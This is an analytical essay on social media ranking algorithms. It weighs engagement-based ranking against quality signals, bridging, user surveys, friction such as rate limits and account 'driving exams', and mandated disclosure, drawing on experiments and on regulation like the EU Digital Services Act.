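In the Lawfare article *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that companies pursue engagement at users' expense. They argue that a platform lasts only if people have good experiences on it and advertisers want to appear there. Instagram's users click on clickbait but often say in surveys that it wasn't worthwhile, so the company uses the surveys to counteract the clicks. It also refuses to recommend sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement they attract.

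Three of the four authors work at Meta, which owns Instagram and helps fund Lawfare, and they give no figures for what these measures achieve. They accept that relying too much on engagement can lead people to consume and produce sensationalist posts. They therefore disagree with Massachi more about companies' motives than about the mechanism he describes.

Massachi's account of hill-climbing requires only that companies judge their teams by engagement, not that executives want harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie employees' performance measures and incentives closely to engagement. Cunningham likewise says that individual teams often have short-run engagement targets even though their leaders care more about retention. Executives can therefore want a healthy platform while their staff earn promotions for increasing the number of comments.

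Researchers have found that ranking has little effect on people's wellbeing. Large changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major ranking change and found no difference in wellbeing. The experiments on Meta's platforms and X also found no effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties. However, Piccardi and colleagues did shift it by directly reordering hostile posts, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024).

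Harm can be concentrated even when the average effect is small, since a 1% change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Like the retention experiments, these would miss any change that reached both groups, such as the angrier posts Massachi predicts in the gravity well argument. In the browser-extension experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts then wrote less toxic posts themselves, which suggests that such effects exist.

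## The alternatives: quality signals, friction and different company goals

If ranking by engagement rewards harmful posts, a platform could rank by quality instead, as Massachi suggests in his 2022 slides. The company would write down what makes content good or bad, publish the criteria so that outsiders can criticise them, and train models to estimate how well each item meets them. His example is Google Search, whose criteria for high quality include expertise, a good reputation and clear information about who is responsible for a page.

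The proposal may be as much Allen's as Massachi's. The appendix that contains it mentions spotting misinformation trends before they "show up in your office". The phrase is odd for Massachi's policy audience but natural for the medical audience of Allen's *Social Media and the Spread of Harmful Content* (2022), presented two weeks earlier.

### PageRank as a quality signal

A quality-ranked system relies less on a user's past clicks and more on how the rest of the internet treats an item. PageRank, Google's founding algorithm, scores a page by the links that point to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more.

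Allen tested PageRank on the posts he had collected to measure misinformation amplification. He scored websites and social media accounts together, then compared the accounts that had posted misinformation with the sources fact checkers had used to establish the truth. He reports that the misinformation accounts rarely scored above 1.25, while the accurate sources often scored above 1.5. Allen conceded that PageRank "isn't a panacea". The White House's Twitter account was an exception, and more exceptions appeared as the 2022 midterms approached, when fact checkers caught candidates, who tend to have high scores, making false claims about their own records and their opponents' policies.

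The test was also fairly easy. Fact checkers presumably get most of their facts from public agencies and established publications, which many sites link to. Most people who post accurately about their job or their town have almost no links to them, and Allen's comparison leaves them out. The test therefore can't show how far PageRank separates true from false rather than well-known from obscure.

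A platform can combine quality with engagement by multiplying the two. In the earlier example of a calm post and an angry one, invented quality estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 reverse the order:

| | Engagement score | Quality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Angry post | 0.46 | 0.3 | 0.138 |

The angry post started with 2.3 times the calm post's score, so the calm post moves ahead only if the angry post's quality estimate is below about 0.39. To make quality matter more, a company would have to reduce engagement's influence on the score.

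In his 2024 essay *Why Is Instagram Search More Harmful Than Google Search?*, Allen explains how requiring evidence of quality differs from demoting bad posts, which Facebook already did. He guesses that Instagram's formula is something like the probability of engagement minus ten times the probability that a post breaks the rules. Such a penalty misses any harmful post that the software fails to recognise. If posts need evidence of quality to rank well, such a post from an unknown account starts near the bottom. This makes evasion harder, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers.

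People game quality signals too. Bradshaw (2019), in *Disinformation optimised*, recalls that in December 2016, when PageRank was 18 years old, Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi site. Still, getting respected sites to link to a page takes more work than writing an angrier post, so quality signals probably make manipulation harder.

### What the search comparisons show

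Massachi's evidence that quality ranking works is a slide comparing two numbers. Misinformation made up 2% of Google's results for conspiracy-related searches, and about 1% of everything people saw on Facebook in 2016. Taken literally, this means Google did worse. He presumably meant that Google did nearly as well on difficult searches as Facebook did on everything, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Google's counts search results whether or not anyone looked at them.

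Zuckerberg gave the Facebook figure without publishing any data to support it, and experts told Poynter (2016) that nobody could calculate such a number. It may still have been roughly right for a typical user. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The figure for the median Facebook user was 1.1%, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

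The Google figure comes from a 2019 comparison of search engines, Stanford FSI's *Bing's Top Search Results Contain an Alarming Amount of Disinformation*. The researchers chose neutral searches on subjects that attract conspiracy theories, such as "fluoride", and rated the top 50 results for each. Across 12 searches, Google returned 13 bad results out of 600 (2.2%), and Bing returned at least 125 (21%). This is a much better comparison than Massachi's because it used the same searches for both companies. Bing is also a search engine, so the gap suggests that the quality of results depends heavily on how well a company estimates quality.

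Google did badly on a thirteenth search, for the exact phrase "Who was behind 9/11". The researchers counted 27 of the top 50 results as far-right, untrustworthy or from Russian state media. Those 27 can't be among the 13, and adding them would raise Google's share to 6.2%. The phrase is an example of a "data void", a search for which little good material exists. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* describes another. When people checking a false story searched for its phrase "engineered famine", 63% of their searches brought up unreliable results, while searches without the word "engineered" brought up none.

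In 2024, Allen compared Instagram's search results for "bulimia" with Google's. Three of Instagram's top 15 posts broke the National Eating Disorders Association's guidelines on what to share. Google's top results were nearly all from medical organisations. When he used Google to search only Instagram, he again got hospitals and eating disorder charities, so Instagram had good posts but didn't rank them highly. He had also calculated PageRank for 20 million Instagram accounts, and almost none of the accounts in Instagram's own results had a measurable score.

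This comparison used one search term on one person's phone, and Allen found inappropriate pictures in Google's image search too. It also concerns search, where users say what they want. A hospital is a good result for someone who types "bulimia", but few people open a feed to see posts from hospitals. Allen suggests that Instagram could favour accounts that know their subject and care about their audience over those that only want to collect followers. That is a sensible aim for a feed, but those qualities are much harder to judge than medical expertise.

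### Who decides what quality is

Massachi proposes publishing the criteria, which would let people object to them, but the company would still write them. Criteria such as reputation also favour established institutions, which are sometimes wrong. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, gave the usual reply to Hendrix (2024) for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*: "Not making a choice is still a choice." Ranking political posts by engagement is also a choice that nobody voted for, and it favours the most entertaining posts.

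A company could instead ask users what they think of posts. Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 that five of the seven platforms at their workshop surveyed users about individual posts and trained models to predict the answers. On one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, explaining about 4% of the variation. Users could also set their own ranking criteria. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system that let people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, told Hendrix that only 1% or 2% of people use the controls they already have.

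A more promising idea is to reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Bridging also helps with a weakness of surveys. People often enjoy attacks on their opponents, but such posts score badly under bridging because the opponents rarely like them. Bridging doesn't require anyone to judge what is true, but it would still reward a falsehood that both sides like and might not reward an unpopular truth.

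### Trials of re-ranked feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several of these ideas on 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each user either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that software rated as constructive, for example because they showed compassion or reasoning.
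- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that defied stereotypes about the parties.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed.

Together, the alternatives reduced partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, a small change, but one that would undo about two and a half years of the gap's long-term rise in the United States. Users spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations). Seven of the ten outcomes the researchers chose in advance, including news knowledge, did not clearly change.

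Adding news is the closest of the five to Massachi's proposal. It reduced hostility by 0.044 SD, but it also worsened users' experiences by 0.068 SD. The version that moved constructive posts up and outrage down reduced hostility about as much (0.042 SD) without clearly worsening experiences, so it looks like the better option.

The increase on X suggests that a healthier feed doesn't have to reduce a platform's usage. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

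Removing bad sources has been less effective at changing minds. In a three-month experiment around the 2020 election, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut what users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on users' attitudes or beliefs. The University of Technology Sydney points out that this removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and that Facebook was already taking emergency measures against falsehoods at the time.

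Neither trial could test Massachi's main hope, that different rewards would change what people post. Publishers and politicians had no reason to adapt to a feed that only a few thousand people saw. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, but nobody has shown this.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried to get round this problem by simulating an entire platform. Their 500 users were language models that could post, repost and follow one another. Favouring constructive posts weakened the link between how extreme users were and how much attention they got, and slightly increased the number of users who followed the other side, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly but gave extreme users more influence.

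Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the structure of social media, because they appear even without engagement ranking. Their basic model doesn't establish that, since it drew half of each user's timeline from posts with high engagement. The chronological version is better evidence, because partisan separation persisted there too. But simulated users may not behave like people, and *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents such simulations as a way to compare ideas before testing them on humans.

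### Friction

Larooij and Törnberg blame reposting in particular. People repost what provokes them, and others find and follow new accounts through those reposts. None of the six changes they tried made reposting harder, but Massachi's proposals would. In his *MIT Technology Review* essay, he calls for a less powerful share button, limits on group size, and two kinds of friction that he names after road safety measures.

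Massachi's first form of friction is a "driving exam". New accounts would have to earn access to the most easily abused features by waiting, building up goodwill or doing things that are hard to automate. He expects spammers to pass, but wants the work to be manageable for three fake accounts and too much for a thousand. The second is a "speed bump", which temporarily locks people out of a feature they use too fast, for example by commenting on a thousand videos an hour. The general rule is that beyond some threshold, each action should be harder than the last.

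Suppose someone can post in five groups freely, then has to wait one minute before the sixth post, two before the seventh, four before the eighth, and so on. Most people would never notice the limit. The twelfth post would go out about two hours after the fifth, and the twentieth more than three weeks after it, so nobody could use one account to post a hoax in 400 groups in an hour.

People could still get around a speed bump by using 80 accounts that each post in five groups, so speed bumps need to be paired with driving exams. A waiting period would do little by itself, because all 80 accounts can wait at the same time. The exam has to take effort for each account, which is harder to arrange than it was in 2021 because AI can now do many of the tasks that used to require a person.

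Massachi favors smaller groups because, he argues, a thousand people in a school gym can't have a good conversation, yet platforms put 10,000 in a group and expect one. When someone at his Harvard talk asked what to do about this, he said he was improvising and suggested giving large groups more structure, such as tools for making decisions or for hearing speakers on each side.

Kathy Pham, a computer scientist who responded to the talk, asked about legitimate users who don't fit the criteria. She mentioned that real-name rules had put some people in danger. A listener from Pakistan added that women and queer people there often keep several accounts to avoid surveillance by their families or the state. Massachi agreed that this was a concern and said that actions that are easy to abuse should become harder as people repeat them, instead of being hard at the start, so that nobody is locked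 out.

That answer works well for speed bumps but less well for driving exams, which are designed to burden users at the start. A human rights activist who needs a new account today can't wait a month for it to become useful. Speed bumps also affect some honest people, such as volunteers sharing flood warnings with dozens of local groups. A platform could exempt them, but someone would then have to decide who qualifies, a kind of judgement Massachi wants to avoid.

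There is less experimental evidence for friction than for re-ranking. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment that minimised reshared posts on Facebook and found no effect on political attitudes. But Massachi mainly wants to reduce spam, hoaxes and harassment, and political attitudes are a poor measure of those.

### What companies measure and disclose

Massachi calls top-line metrics the "gravity" that drives everything else in a company. Short tests can make good changes look bad on those metrics. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. Within three months it had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. On that schedule, YouTube would have seen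 only the loss. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years.

Companies could run longer tests and measure harm alongside engagement in each one. In the earlier sequence of four product changes, the design team would then have seen its quick-share button raise harmful views from 1.7% to 2.1%, and would have had to justify the increase. But once people's promotions depend on a harm figure, they have a reason to define harm more narrowly, so outsiders need some way to check the figure.

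Massachi wants platforms to be required to publish the prevalence of harmful content, meaning its share of everything users see, and how many users see one, two, three or more harmful posts in a given period. The second figure matters because an average doesn't show whether exposure is concentrated among some users. In the 2020 data, 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources.

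He also wants platforms to release large daily or weekly random samples of the public posts people see. Outsiders could then apply their own definitions of harm. If 1% of views were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would put the figure between about 0.8% and 1.2%. A sample that size would work less well for rare harms, since something that makes up one view in 10,000 would appear about once.

Researchers can do some of this without the platforms' help. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals* describes a study of about 2.6 million posts on six platforms in four EU countries. On selected topics such as health and migration, about 20% of what TikTok users saw was misleading or false. That figure isn't comparable to Facebook's 1.1%, which covers posts on every subject and counts only known repeat offenders.

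A profit-seeking company has little reason to publish any of this voluntarily, or to keep a safeguard it no longer wants. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025, and with it the labels that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues had used to identify untrustworthy sources. Massachi answers this problem with his comparison to pollution. The comparison is reasonable, but a regulator can measure a tonne of sulphur dioxide far more easily than a harmful post, and much harmful speech is legal. Rules about disclosure and design are easier to defend than a charge on what people say.

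In July 2022 Massachi complained that no law required platforms to provide data showing that they were safe. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted that October, requires platforms to explain the main criteria they use to recommend content. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the risks their ranking creates, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Integrity Institute's *Research* page now offers a guide to using that access. The Act does not require the random samples Massachi wants.

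American rules on feed design mostly concern children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both passed in 2024, restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. An industry group has challenged the California law as a restriction on speech.

The EU also requires the largest platforms to offer every user a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The simplest way to comply is a chronological feed, but in the 2020 experiment that kind of feed showed Facebook users more content from untrustworthy sources. A feed ranked by published quality criteria, without using personal data, would also comply.
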